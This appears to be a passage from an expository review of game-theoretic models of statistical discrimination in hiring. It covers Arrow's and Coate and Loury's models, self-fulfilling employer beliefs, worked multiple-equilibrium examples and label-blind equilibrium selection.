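# How group membership can decide which labour-market equilibrium is played

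## Background: several possible outcomes and a label that chooses between them

Hiring involves two decisions that depend on each other. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill before they know what jobs they will find, and employers decide what jobs to create before they know how skilled their applicants will be. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They often find that the same workers and employers could settle into more than one lasting pattern of behaviour, and that one pattern is better for everybody than another. Since the early 1970s, some economists have used this to explain inequality between groups. If employers can see which group an applicant belongs to, group membership may determine which pattern each group ends up in, even when the groups began with the same abilities and opportunities.

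### One game with two equilibria

A small game can illustrate the idea. A worker chooses whether to train. Without seeing that choice, an employer decides whether to open a skilled post. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first and the employer's second.

| | Employer opens a skilled post | Employer opens none |
|---|---|---|
| Worker trains | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Worker does not train | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

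A trained worker who finds no skilled post loses 1 because of the cost of training. An employer who opens a skilled post and gets an untrained worker also loses 1. When a trained worker fills a skilled post, the worker and the employer each gain 2.

An equilibrium is a set of choices and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own choice and the beliefs are correct. In one equilibrium, the worker trains and the employer opens a post. A worker who expects a post earns 2 by training and 0 by not training, and an employer who expects a trained worker earns 2 by opening the post and 0 otherwise. In another, the worker doesn't train and the employer doesn't open a post. Both earn 0, but a worker who expects no post would lose 1 by training, and an employer who expects no training would lose 1 by opening a post.

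If *p* is the chance that the worker has trained, an employer's expected payoff from opening a post is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* exceeds one-third. The worker's expected payoff from training is the same, with the chance of a post in place of *p*. When both chances are exactly one-third, both sides are indifferent. This gives a third equilibrium, in which a third of workers train, employers open posts a third of the time, and everyone's average payoff is zero. This equilibrium is unstable. If employers became slightly more optimistic, they would all open posts and every worker would have reason to train; if they became slightly less optimistic, they would open no posts and no worker would have reason to train. The other two equilibria are stable, meaning that beliefs return to them after a small error.

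Both parties prefer the equilibrium with training to the one without, so economists say that the first Pareto-dominates the second and call the two Pareto-ranked. An analyst cannot predict the outcome from this ranking alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual argument for predicting an equilibrium, which is that people could not all believe any other forecast, because at least one of them would then want to do something else. This argument rules out every outcome that is not an equilibrium, so it yields a single prediction only if the game has just one equilibrium.

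When a game has more than one equilibrium, an analyst needs a selection rule to determine which one people play. A label-blind rule depends only on the fundamentals that define the game, such as costs, wages, payoffs and the accuracy of tests, so it selects the same equilibrium for identical groups. One example is Pareto-efficient selection, which picks the equilibrium that every party prefers to every other. A label-dependent rule can select different equilibria for identical groups because their names differ.

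All of this depends on employers not knowing whether a worker has trained. If they could see this before responding, workers would train, knowing that they would get a post, and the bad outcome would not last. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose 1973 paper began this line of work, also required employers to lack information. Fang and Moro (2010) recount in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that Arrow's employers see a worker's race for free but must pay to learn how productive the worker is. If they could learn this for free too, they would have no reason to use race as a substitute.

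### The same game with two groups

Now let the workers belong to two groups, W and B, with identical payoffs. Each worker meets an employer, and both know the worker's group, so employers can set different policies for W and B applicants. Suppose employers open skilled posts only for W workers, and only W workers train.

An employer earns 2 by opening a post for a W applicant but would lose 1 by opening one for a B applicant, who has not trained. A W worker gains 2 from training, and a B worker who trained alone would lose 1. So nobody has a reason to change, and every belief is correct. This is a discriminatory equilibrium because employers hold different beliefs about two groups that began identical.

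The payoffs do not determine that B ends up in the worse position. The pattern with the two groups swapped is also an equilibrium, as are the two patterns in which both groups train or neither does. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, finds that economic theory explains little about which groups suffer discrimination or why some identities become salient and others do not; most papers simply cite history.

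W also gains nothing from B's misfortune here. Each B worker forgoes 2, as does each employer who meets one, while W workers receive 2 whatever happens to B. Groups like these are separable, meaning that their outcomes do not affect one another, so an analyst can study each alone. Fang and Moro report the same property in the best-known full model of hiring, which Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993. If the group in the worse equilibrium moved to the better one, the other group's outcome would not change.

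Myerson describes a similar game without employers. On each of two islands, people meet in pairs and behave in either a friendly or an aggressive way. Two friendly people get 50 each, and two aggressive people get 20 each. If a friendly person meets an aggressive one, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. The payoffs are the same on both islands and the inhabitants are equally rational, but on one island everybody expects friendliness and on the other everybody expects aggression. A reformer who behaved in a friendly way on the aggressive island would get 0 instead of 20. In the hiring game, W and B are in the same labour market, and the same employers switch between two sets of expectations depending on the applicant's group.

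### Why a label can do this

The argument so far shows that nobody gains by ignoring the label once everyone else acts on it, but it doesn't explain how everyone came to act on it. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, regard this gap as a weakness of models in Arrow's tradition, which lack a mechanism to explain why employer and worker should both condition their behaviour on a trait assumed to be irrelevant to both. Game theorists and macroeconomists have described such conditioning in other settings, and three of their ideas help here.

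A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, put puzzles to small and admittedly unscientific samples. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails, so a random pair of them would have matched about three times in four. Asked where to meet a stranger in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, though Schelling thought this might be because the sample lived in New Haven. The clues people use include precedent, symmetry and "who the parties are and what they know about each other". One puzzle resembles the case of W and B. Three players, known only as A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, the player whose letter stood first won $3, the next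 $2 and the last $1; otherwise nobody won anything. Of the 16 people who played C, 14 wrote ABC. They accepted the smallest prize because they could see what the others would write, and only the letter they had been assigned put them last. In hiring, the corresponding clue would be race, caste or gender. On the theory of Basu (2017), in *Discrimination as Focal Point*, these matter in equilibrium because they have acquired this kind of salience.

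The game theorist Robert Aumann formalized the idea of a shared signal as the correlated equilibrium. Some chance event occurs, and each player learns something about it that amounts to a suggestion of what to do. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them while the others follow theirs. In the simplest examples in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987), all the players see the same event. Suppose two people get nothing unless they coordinate, and can do so in two ways, one giving them 2 and 1 and the other 1 and 2. If they let a coin toss decide, each averages 1.5, and neither would gain by going against the result. Any such mixture of ordinary equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. In the training game the applicant's label can serve as the coin, with W meaning "train and open" and B meaning "do neither".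 If a share *s* of applicants belong to W, the average payoff is 2*s*. But a worker keeps the same label, whereas a coin is tossed afresh each time and luck evens out, so the average of 2*s* combines one group that always gets 2 with another that always gets 0. Aumann also gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is better for a player whatever the other does, so a coin toss gives no one a reason to choose differently. A signal that everyone sees can steer players only towards something that was already an equilibrium, so between separable groups a label can affect the outcome only where there are several equilibria to choose from.

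Macroeconomists reached a similar idea through market psychology. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, call a variable extrinsic if it has no effect on an economy's fundamentals, which in their model are people's preferences and endowments. They nicknamed such variables "sunspots" after the nineteenth-century economist Jevons's attempt to explain the business cycle by real ones. By their definition, sunspots matter if anyone's consumption depends on them. Cass and Shell proved that sunspots cannot matter in their model when everybody shares the same beliefs and can trade in advance on every contingency. They can matter when some people are born after the sunspot has appeared, too late to insure against it. Group labels are loosely similar, since nobody can insure before birth against being born into B. In their simplest examples, the sunspot picks among equilibria that the economy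 would have had anyway, as the label does in the training game, but Shell (2007), in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, warns that most sunspot equilibria are more complicated. Shell also reports Yves Balasko's description of a sunspot equilibrium as an asymmetric solution to symmetric equations, which fits the two groups well.

Aumann, Cass and Shell show that people can rationally let an irrelevant signal guide them, but they do not explain why people would choose one signal over another. Schelling's focal points do offer a reason, though it relies on culture and history, which are not part of the payoffs.

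### Two other explanations of unequal outcomes

Economists have two other explanations for why employers treat groups differently, and both rest on a real difference in the fundamentals. In Gary Becker's 1957 theory, the difference is in employers' tastes. They dislike hiring Black workers who are just as productive as white ones. Arrow objected that unprejudiced employers should earn more and eventually take over a competitive market. Onuchic describes later models that meet this objection by making job search slow and costly. If some employers refuse Black applicants, those applicants will accept lower wages elsewhere, so unprejudiced employers have a reason to offer them less.

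We can add distaste to the training game by making an employer lose *d* whenever a B worker fills a skilled post. If *d* is more than 2, employers never profit from opening a skilled post for a B worker, and the good equilibrium no longer exists for that group. A milder distaste leaves both equilibria in place but makes the good one harder to reach, so prejudice can add to the effect of self-fulfilling beliefs. With *d* equal to 1, employers need to believe that two-thirds of B workers have trained, instead of the one-third needed without distaste.

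Edmund Phelps, writing in 1972, supposed that employers have no such tastes but see productivity only through an imperfect test. In Fang and Moro's presentation, an employer's best estimate of a worker's skill is a weighted average of the worker's own score and the average skill of the worker's group:

estimate = *k* × score + (1 − *k*) × group average, where *k* = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of test error).

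The noisier the test, the smaller *k* becomes and the more the group average counts. Inequality can arise because one group has a lower average, for whatever outside reason, or because the test is less accurate for one group. Suppose both groups average 50, and that *k* is one-half for W and one-quarter for B. A score of 70 then earns a W worker an estimate of 60 and a B worker 55, while a score of 30 earns the W worker 40 and the B worker 45. Strong B candidates lose and weak ones gain, but the two groups' average wages are equal. To explain a gap in average pay with a noisy test, theorists have to add another assumption, such as that employers dislike risk.

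Economists classify both Phelps's and Arrow's theories as statistical discrimination, because in both an employer uses group membership to infer something unobserved. Phelps assumed that the groups differ from the start, in skill or in how well a test measures it, whereas Arrow assumed identical groups and derived the difference from employers' beliefs and workers' responses to them. Fang and Moro describe how models like Arrow's are usually built. The modeller starts with a single group that has several possible equilibria, then attaches labels and lets each labelled group settle in a different one. Observing that B workers have less training, and that employers know it, is not enough to tell whether Phelps or Arrow is right. But if Arrow is right, B workers and employers could move together to the better equilibrium and stay there, with no change in anyone's costs, tastes or tests.

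Everything particular to Arrow's account therefore depends on the group label selecting the equilibrium. Patty and Penn remark that this selection plays the role that unequal tests play in Phelps's theory. On their reading, employers can treat two otherwise identical groups differently because the equilibrium that an employer and a worker play depends on the worker's group. This is the claim to examine, first in fuller models of hiring and then against evidence of how people behave.

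## Theory: how two identical groups can settle in different equilibria

In the training game, every worker faces the same cost, and an employer knows nothing about an applicant except their group. Real employers also look at school records, interviews and trial periods, and some people learn a skill more easily than others. Economists have included these features in fuller models of hiring, in which the share of a group that trains can be anywhere between none and all.

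Blume (2004), in *The Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, traces the idea behind these models to two writers of the 1940s, Robert Merton and Gunnar Myrdal. Myrdal described a vicious circle in which white prejudice kept Black Americans' living standards, health and education low, and these conditions supported the prejudice. Blume observes that the older work concentrated on decisions by the dominant group. Arrow also modelled the decisions of the disadvantaged group, whose members have less reason to train if they expect employers to turn them away.

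### Arrow's model: a wage that depends on the group

*The Theory of Discrimination* (Arrow 1971) began as a Princeton working paper, and economists usually cite the revised version published in a Princeton conference volume on discrimination in labour markets (Arrow 1973). Fang and Moro identify three assumptions in the paper: employers can observe a worker's race at no cost, they must incur a cost to learn the worker's productivity, and they start with some belief about how productivity is distributed within each group.

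Each firm in Arrow's model has skilled and unskilled jobs. Anyone can do an unskilled job, but only workers who have paid to acquire a skill can do a skilled one. The cost varies from worker to worker, and *G*(*c*) is the share of workers whose cost is *c* or less. *G* is the same for both groups.

Suppose that an extra skilled worker is worth *f* to a firm, and that the firm must spend *t* to find out whether a worker is skilled. It pays a worker in the skilled job a wage *w* if the worker turns out to be skilled and nothing otherwise. If a share π of the worker's group is skilled, the firm can expect to gain π(*f* − *w*) from each worker it tests. Arrow argued that competition between firms drives profits to zero, so that this gain just covers the cost of the test:

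*t* = π(*f* − *w*), which means that *w* = *f* − *t*/π.

A firm has to test 1/π workers on average to find a skilled one, and the cost of these tests comes out of the skilled worker's wage. If *f* is 10 and *t* is 2, skilled workers earn 7.5 when employers believe that 80% of their group is skilled, but 6 when employers believe that 50% is. Skilled workers in both groups are equally productive, but those in the second group earn less because a larger share of their group fails the test.

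Workers compare this wage with the unskilled wage, *v*, and acquire the skill if the difference is greater than their cost. The share who do so is *G*(*w* − *v*). Employers' belief is correct only if

π = *G*(*w* − *v*),

where *w* itself depends on π. Mathematicians call a solution to such an equation a fixed point, because putting the value in on one side gives the same value back on the other. Suppose that *v* is 3. Acquiring the skill then raises the wage by 4.5 in the group that employers think is 80% skilled and by 3 in the other. If 80% of workers in either group have costs below 4.5 and 50% have costs below 3, both beliefs are self-confirming, and the groups can have different wages and different levels of skill although their costs are the same. (Strictly, *f* and *v* depend on how many workers of each kind the two groups supply together, so Arrow's groups are not completely separable.)

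Fang and Moro point out a gap in the wage contract. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job will eventually get nothing but could have earned 3 in the unskilled job, so no unskilled worker should take the skilled job. But if only skilled workers take it, employers no longer need the group average to judge them and have no reason to pay the groups differently.

### Coate and Loury's model: a standard that depends on the group

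Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, moved the discrimination from wages to job assignment. In their model, everybody in the same job earns the same, but members of one group may be less likely to get the better job. They thought this more realistic because unequal pay for the same work is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect, whereas unequal promotion is more subtle. Most of their paper is about quotas, but it begins with a labour market without them.

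Many identical employers face a larger population of workers from groups W and B. Before meeting any employer, each worker decides whether to become qualified, at a personal cost that may represent working hard at school or developing good work habits. Workers and employers then meet at random. The employer sees the worker's group and a test result θ between 0 and 1, but not whether the worker is qualified. The test could be an interview or a period of observation in an entry-level post. The employer then gives the worker one of two jobs. Everybody can do the ordinary job, and Coate and Loury set its payoff to zero for both sides. The better job is worth ω to any worker who gets it, qualified or not. The employer gains by putting a qualified worker in the better job and loses by putting an unqualified one there.

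**The employer's decision.** Let fq(θ) and fu(θ) measure how common the result θ is among qualified and unqualified workers, and let φ(θ) be the ratio fu(θ)/fq(θ). Coate and Loury assume that this ratio falls as θ rises, so a higher result is stronger evidence that a worker is qualified. Before looking at the result, the employer believes that a share π of the worker's group is qualified. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

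chance that the worker is qualified = π fq(θ) ÷ [π fq(θ) + (1 − π) fu(θ)].

The employer offers the better job if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. If *r* is the size of the gain divided by the size of the loss, this condition becomes

*r* ≥ [(1 − π)/π] × φ(θ).

The employer's standard, *s*\*(π), is the lowest result that satisfies this condition. An employer with a higher opinion of a group needs less evidence about each of its members, so the standard falls as π rises. Two workers with the same result can therefore get different jobs if they belong to different groups.

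**The worker's decision.** Let Fq(*s*) and Fu(*s*) be the chances that a qualified and an unqualified worker fall short of the standard *s*. Becoming qualified raises the chance of getting the better job by the difference between them, so the expected gain is

β(*s*) = ω[Fu(*s*) − Fq(*s*)].

Workers become qualified if their cost is no higher than β(*s*), and the share of the group that does so is *G*(β(*s*)).

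This gain is zero if the standard is so low that everybody gets the better job or so high that nobody does. In between, it rises to a single peak and then falls. When employers raise the standard slightly, the workers who lose the better job are those whose results were just above the old standard. The gain rises while such results are more common among unqualified workers, because the change hurts those workers more, and falls once they are more common among qualified workers. The switch happens where φ equals 1, and it happens only once because φ always falls. For example, if fq(θ) is 2θ and fu(θ) is 2(1 − θ), then Fu(*s*) − Fq(*s*) is 2*s*(1 − *s*). This is 0.18 at a standard of 0.1, reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a standard of 0.5, and is 0.18 again at a standard of 0.9. So an easier standard can discourage training, which is how a quota can backfire in the same model.

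**The equilibrium.** Employers' belief determines the standard, the standard determines the gain from qualifying, and the gain determines how many workers qualify. The belief is self-confirming if

π = *G*(β(*s*\*(π))).

Each group has to satisfy this equation separately. If it has only one solution, employers must hold the same belief about both groups. If it has two, employers can hold one belief about W and the other about B, and be right about both. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) states that having several equilibria without discrimination is both necessary and sufficient for discrimination in Coate and Loury's model.

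### When the equation has several solutions

Coate and Loury's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which there are several solutions. It assumes that φ is continuous, strictly falling and never zero, that *G* is continuous, and that nobody can qualify for free. If there is some standard *s* between 0 and 1 for which

*G*(β(*s*)) > φ(*s*) ÷ [*r* + φ(*s*)],

then the equation has at least two solutions in which some workers qualify. The left side is the share of workers who would qualify if they faced the standard *s*. The right side is the belief that would lead an employer to choose *s*. The condition therefore requires that, at some standard, more workers would qualify than employers need to expect in order to set it.

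To prove the proposition, Coate and Loury compare the two sides as the standard changes. When the standard is near 0 or 1, hardly any workers qualify, but the belief needed to justify the standard stays well above zero. The left side is therefore smaller than the right at both ends, but it is larger at some point in between. Because both sides change smoothly, they must be equal at least once before that point and at least once after it. The condition holds if either ω or *r* is large enough.

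Some of these solutions may not last. Coate and Loury suppose that employers start with a belief, see what share of workers qualify in response, and adopt that share as their next belief. They think a solution that is unstable under this process is less likely to support long-lasting discrimination. Proposition 1 does not by itself guarantee two stable solutions with some qualified workers, or even one. At the highest solution, employers who become more optimistic can lower the standard so far that workers have less reason to qualify, and beliefs may then swing back and forth instead of settling.

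Fang and Moro stress that whether there are several equilibria depends on the shapes of β and *G*. The test with 2*s*(1 − *s*) gives a case with only one that is stable. If an employer's possible gain and loss are equal, the best standard is 1 − π. If costs are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ω is 0.8, the equation becomes

π = 1.6π(1 − π).

Its solutions are 0 and 0.375. The solution at 0 is unstable. If employers came to believe that 1% of workers were qualified, almost 1.6% would qualify, and the share would keep rising to 37.5%. (Proposition 1 does not apply here, since φ falls to zero at the highest possible result.) Both groups would end up at 37.5% whatever employers initially thought of W and B.

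### A test with three results

Coate and Loury also describe a simpler test with three possible results, which are pass, fail and unclear. This test makes a second equilibrium easy to calculate. Suppose the chances of each result are as follows.

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified worker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unqualified worker | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40% of workers, for example, have a cost below 0.4. The better job is worth 0.8 to a worker. An employer gains 1 by giving it to a qualified worker and loses 2 by giving it to an unqualified one.

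Employers know that everyone who passes is qualified and that everyone who fails is not, so they have to make a choice only when the result is unclear. Since the possible loss is twice the possible gain, they accept an unclear result only if the worker is at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. By Bayes' rule, the chance is

0.5π ÷ [0.5π + 0.25(1 − π)] = 2π ÷ (1 + π),

which equals two-thirds when π is one-half. Employers therefore accept unclear results from a group if they believe that more than half of it is qualified, and refuse them if they believe that less than half is.

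If workers expect employers to accept unclear results, a qualified worker is certain to get the better job and an unqualified worker has a 0.25 chance of getting it. Becoming qualified is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so 60% of workers qualify. Because this is more than half, employers are right to accept unclear results. If workers instead expect employers to reject unclear results, a qualified worker gets the better job only by passing, which has a 0.5 chance, and an unqualified worker never gets it. Becoming qualified is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so 40% of workers qualify. Because this is less than half, employers are right to reject unclear results.

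A third equilibrium is at exactly 50%. Employers are then indifferent between accepting and rejecting unclear results, and half of workers qualify if employers accept half of those results. This equilibrium is unstable because if employers' belief rose slightly, they would accept every unclear result and 60% of workers would qualify, while if it fell slightly, they would accept none and 40% would qualify. The other two equilibria are stable because a small change in belief does not alter what employers do.

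| | Good equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers qualified | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Unclear results | accepted | half accepted | refused |
| Share of workers in the better job | 70% | about 44% | 20% |
| Employer's average payoff per worker | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Worker's average payoff, after costs | 0.38 | about 0.23 | 0.08 |

In the good equilibrium, 60% of the group is qualified. All the qualified workers get the better job, as do a quarter of the unqualified workers, for a total of 70% of the group. The employer's average payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. In the bad equilibrium, only the half of qualified workers who pass get the better job. They make up 20% of the group, and the employer's average payoff is 0.2.

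Now suppose that W is in the good equilibrium and B in the bad one. A W worker with an unclear result has a 75% chance of being qualified, compared with about 57% for a B worker. Employers judge these chances correctly, but half of the qualified B workers remain in the ordinary job, while every qualified W worker gets the better one. All the B workers in the better job are qualified, but one in seven of the W workers there is not, so someone who looked only at performance in that job would wrongly conclude that B workers are more capable.

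Every worker prefers the good equilibrium, including those who never qualify. Workers with costs below 0.4 qualify in both equilibria, but they get 0.4 more in the good one because they are certain to get the better job there. Workers with costs above 0.6 qualify in neither. They get nothing in the bad equilibrium but an average of 0.2 in the good one, since a quarter of them get the better job after an unclear result. Workers with costs between 0.4 and 0.6 qualify only in the good equilibrium, where they get between 0.2 and 0.4 after paying their cost, compared with nothing in the bad one.

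Coate and Loury show that the same ranking holds in their general model. Where employers correctly believe that a larger share of a group is qualified, they set a lower standard, so all its members have a better chance of getting the better job. Employers also benefit, because even if they kept the old standard, they would choose from a better pool of workers.

### An equilibrium in which nobody qualifies

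In the three-result example, at least 40% of workers qualify whatever employers believe about the group. Only qualified workers can pass, so a pass proves that the worker is qualified, however low the employer's opinion of the group. Becoming qualified is therefore always worth at least 0.4.

Proposition 1 assumes that φ is never zero, so an unqualified worker might achieve any result that a qualified one might, and no result proves that a worker is qualified. An employer who believes that sufficiently few members of a group are qualified will then attribute even the best result to luck and give none of them the better job. Members of the group therefore gain nothing by qualifying, and none of them do as long as nobody can qualify for free. Under the proposition's assumptions, this outcome is always a stable equilibrium.

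A small change to the example adds a stable equilibrium in which no workers qualify. Suppose that 1 in 100 unqualified workers passes the test by luck, and 74 in 100 fail instead of 75. Employers who believe that less than about 4% of a group is qualified will now refuse even workers who pass, so none will qualify. The other two stable equilibria hardly change, with about 59% and 39% of workers qualified. Small details of the test can therefore determine whether a group could get stuck with no qualified workers.

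### Why the bad equilibrium persists

An employer who sees that B workers could do as well as W workers still cannot profit by being the only one to change its hiring policy. In the three-result example, an employer who refuses unclear results earns an average of 0.2 per B worker. One who started accepting them would earn only 0.1, because the share of B workers who are qualified would stay at 40% and too many of the extra recruits would be unqualified. Coate and Loury explain that a single employer's policy does not affect training because workers do not know which employer they will meet. To break the stereotype, employers have to act together or the government has to intervene. In the example, more than half of employers would have to start accepting unclear results from B workers before enough of those workers qualified to justify it.

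B workers face a similar problem. When one worker qualifies, employers can expect slightly more of the whole group, but the worker receives no reward for this benefit to others. Fang and Moro regard this spillover as the main reason the model has several equilibria.

In Blume's simplified version of the model, the bad equilibrium can disappear if enough employers value skilled workers so highly that they will hire from the group whatever they believe about it. Workers train whenever their chance of a job is greater than *c*/*w*, where *c* is the cost of training and *w* is the wage for skilled work. If these employers' job offers alone raise the chance above *c*/*w*, the bad equilibrium no longer exists. If the wage were five times the cost of training, they would need to offer jobs to slightly more than a fifth of workers.

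A single employer who hired everyone would not face this problem. In the three-result example, such an employer would announce that unclear results were acceptable, and so earn 0.4 from each B worker instead of 0.2. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) draws a similar contrast within Coate and Loury's model. An employer who considers how its hiring policy affects workers' skills ends up, in a certain sense, treating the groups alike, while one who only reacts to workers' existing skills may not. Coate and Loury add that even a sole employer could sustain the bad equilibrium by mistaking its results for a difference in innate ability and never testing another standard. With many employers, discrimination can persist even if none of them makes that mistake.

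Competition between employers might offer another way out, but Coate and Loury's assumptions restrict it. Employers in the example earn twice as much from W workers as from B workers, so they would like to pay W workers more to attract them, or avoid hiring B workers altogether. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay and fair-hiring laws prevent both. They also assume that all employers have the same beliefs, and leave open what would happen if beliefs differed at first and workers had some choice of employer. Trained B workers might then seek out the employers who gave them a fairer chance.

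Ryoo (1995), in *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, objects that the discriminatory equilibria of Arrow and of Coate and Loury disappear if workers can post a bond that they forfeit when they turn out to be unqualified. Suppose the bond in the three-result example is 0.9. An unqualified worker would turn down the better job, because it is worth only 0.8 and taking it would mean losing the bond. Employers could then offer the job to anyone willing to post the bond, whatever their group or test result. Qualifying would be worth the full 0.8, and 80% of each group would do it. The gap in Arrow's contract has the same source, since a worker who gives up the unskilled wage and then earns nothing has in effect forfeited a bond.

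Ryoo's objection shows that the theory needs both imperfect information and something that prevents workers from backing their claims to be qualified. People starting their careers may not have the money for a bond, and may fear that an employer will keep it on a pretext. The objection is strongest where employers can reliably discover a worker's skill soon after hiring.

The assumption of fixed wages matters less. Fang and Moro note that it can be relaxed without changing the main results, as long as the value of one worker's output does not depend on how many others do the same job. Hayashi (2019), in *Self-fulfilling regression and statistical discrimination*, also finds that several equilibria are possible when competing employers pay each worker the output they expect given that worker's test result. In this model, employers' belief about how strongly test scores predict productivity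 influences how much effort workers put in, and that effort then makes the belief correct.

### How far the argument reaches

Coate and Loury claim only to show that statistical discrimination is "a logically consistent notion", but their result means that a lasting difference in qualifications need not reflect an original difference in ability or opportunity.

In the three-result example, however, both stable equilibria exist only if the value of the better job lies between two-thirds and 1. Below that range, so few workers qualify that employers never accept unclear results. Above it, more than half qualify even when employers refuse unclear results, so refusing them no longer makes sense. Fang and Moro also explain that a suitable case is easy to construct, because the theorist is free to choose how workers' costs of qualifying are distributed. The theorist can pick any standard, calculate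 what share of workers employers must believe are qualified in order to set it, and calculate how much workers would then gain from qualifying. The standard is an equilibrium if exactly that share of workers have costs below the gain, so the theorist assumes that they do. Repeating this for a second standard gives a second equilibrium, provided that the gain is larger where the believed share is higher.

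As in the training game, the equations do not determine which group gets the worse equilibrium. Blume says explanations that leave this open "beg the question".

It is also hard to tell from outcomes alone whether a labour market has more than one equilibrium. Suppose researchers find 60% of W workers and 40% of B workers qualified, as in the example. They can infer that 40% of B workers have costs below 0.4, but not how many have costs below 0.6, because no B worker has been offered that large an incentive to qualify. If the share is 60%, as it is for W, the good equilibrium is also available to B. If it is only 45%, employers would never find it worthwhile to accept unclear results from B workers, so B has only the bad equilibrium. The data would look the same in both cases. Assuming that the groups have identical costs would settle the matter, but that assumption is what is in dispute.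 *Is Discrimination Due to a Coordination Failure?* sets out a model with several equilibria and tests it on data about Black and white men, and the results point more towards structural differences in the wage schedules the two groups face.

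## Theory: what it assumes to select the Pareto-efficient equilibrium

An analyst can get a single prediction from a model of hiring with several equilibria by supposing that every group plays its best one. In their model, Coate and Loury call a self-confirming belief Pareto efficient if it is the largest solution of

π = *G*(β(*s*\*(π))).

In the three-result example, the solutions are 40%, 50% and 60%, so the efficient belief is 60%. Coate and Loury do not assume that people will hold this belief.

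Patty and Penn (2022) make this assumption in *Ban The Box?*. The paper is about the campaign to stop employers from asking about criminal records, but its model applies to any marker that divides applicants into two groups. In each group, some workers can qualify at a low cost, while for the rest the cost exceeds the wage. Patty and Penn call the share of workers with low costs the group's potential.

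Suppose a group's potential is 80% and its low-cost workers can qualify at a cost of 0.5. An employer pays a wage of 1 and gets output worth 2 from a qualified worker and nothing from an unqualified one. A quarter of qualified workers pass a test, three-quarters of unqualified workers fail it, and everyone else gets an unclear result. If employers hire workers with unclear results, a qualified worker always gets a job and an unqualified worker gets one 25% of the time. Qualifying then raises a worker's expected wage by 0.75, so all the low-cost workers qualify. If employers reject workers with unclear results, qualifying raises the expected wage by only 0.25 and nobody qualifies. In a third equilibrium, employers hire half of the workers with unclear results and 25% of the group qualifies.

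Patty and Penn prove that whenever their model has several equilibria, both sides prefer the one with the most qualified workers. They study only that equilibrium, with and without the marker, so that hiding the marker cannot change the outcome merely by changing which equilibrium people play. (One of their footnotes states the opposite, apparently by mistake, because a later footnote cites it in support of this assumption.)

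An analyst who selects the Pareto-efficient equilibrium makes four assumptions. The first is that workers and employers all rank the equilibria in the same order. The second is that they reach the best one without anyone coordinating them. The third is that the equilibrium they play depends only on the group's fundamentals, not on its name or past. The fourth is that they continue to play the best equilibrium when a policy changes the game.

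### Identical groups under a label-blind rule

If the groups are separable, the assumption about fundamentals alone rules out discrimination between identical groups. The proof has four steps, in which *X* stands for all of a group's fundamentals.

1. Because the groups are separable, the beliefs that could be self-confirming for a group depend only on its own *X*.
2. A label-blind rule selects one of these beliefs, σ(*X*), using nothing but *X*.
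3. If W and B have the same *X*, then σ(*X*) is the same for both, so employers hold the same belief about both groups.
4. Employers with the same belief set the same standard, so a W worker and a B worker with the same test result get the same job.

The argument holds even if the rule selects a bad belief. In the three-result example, a rule that always selects the largest solution puts both groups at 60%, and a rule that always selects the smallest puts both at 40%. To put W at 60% and B at 40%, a rule has to use the group's name as well as *X*. An analyst who adopts Pareto-efficient selection therefore assumes, rather than finds, that Arrow's kind of discrimination is absent. Patty and Penn acknowledge this, writing that their focus on efficient equilibria separates their analysis from Coate and Loury's, in which group membership acts as the selection device.

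The proof requires a deterministic selection rule. If a separate coin toss selected each group's equilibrium, neither group's name would give it an advantage, but W and B could still end up in different equilibria.

It also requires the groups to be exactly identical. In the example from Patty and Penn's model, employers accept unclear results only if at least 25% of the group is qualified. A group with a potential of 26% has an equilibrium in which all 26% qualify, and it plays that equilibrium under the efficient rule. In a group with a potential of 24%, nobody qualifies in any equilibrium. A gap of two percentage points in potential therefore produces a gap of 26 points in qualification. An observer who thought the groups were practically the same might wrongly conclude that their names had selected different equilibria.

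Some game theorists have made label-blindness a general requirement of rational play. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten 1988) proposed criteria for selecting a single equilibrium as the solution of any game. Harsanyi and Selten required the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the context in which people play it (van Damme 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution, meaning that if exchanging the names of two players or two strategies leaves the game unchanged, the theory has to treat them alike. The hiring game with two identical groups has this symmetry, since exchanging W and B changes nobody's payoffs.

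Schelling's focal points conflict with the requirement because they depend on names. In his puzzle with players A, B and C, almost everybody who played C wrote the order ABC. Exchanging the letters leaves the payoffs unchanged, so a theory that ignores names cannot favour that order. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* gives another example, in which common knowledge of who moves first seems to favour one of two equilibria.

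Ignoring names can also make everyone worse off. In the game that Aumann's two players settled by tossing a coin, with payoffs of 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, Harsanyi and Selten select the equilibrium in which each person chooses at random, because of symmetry. Each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they make different choices five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of two-thirds. If they followed a convention such as letting the elder decide, even the younger would get 1.

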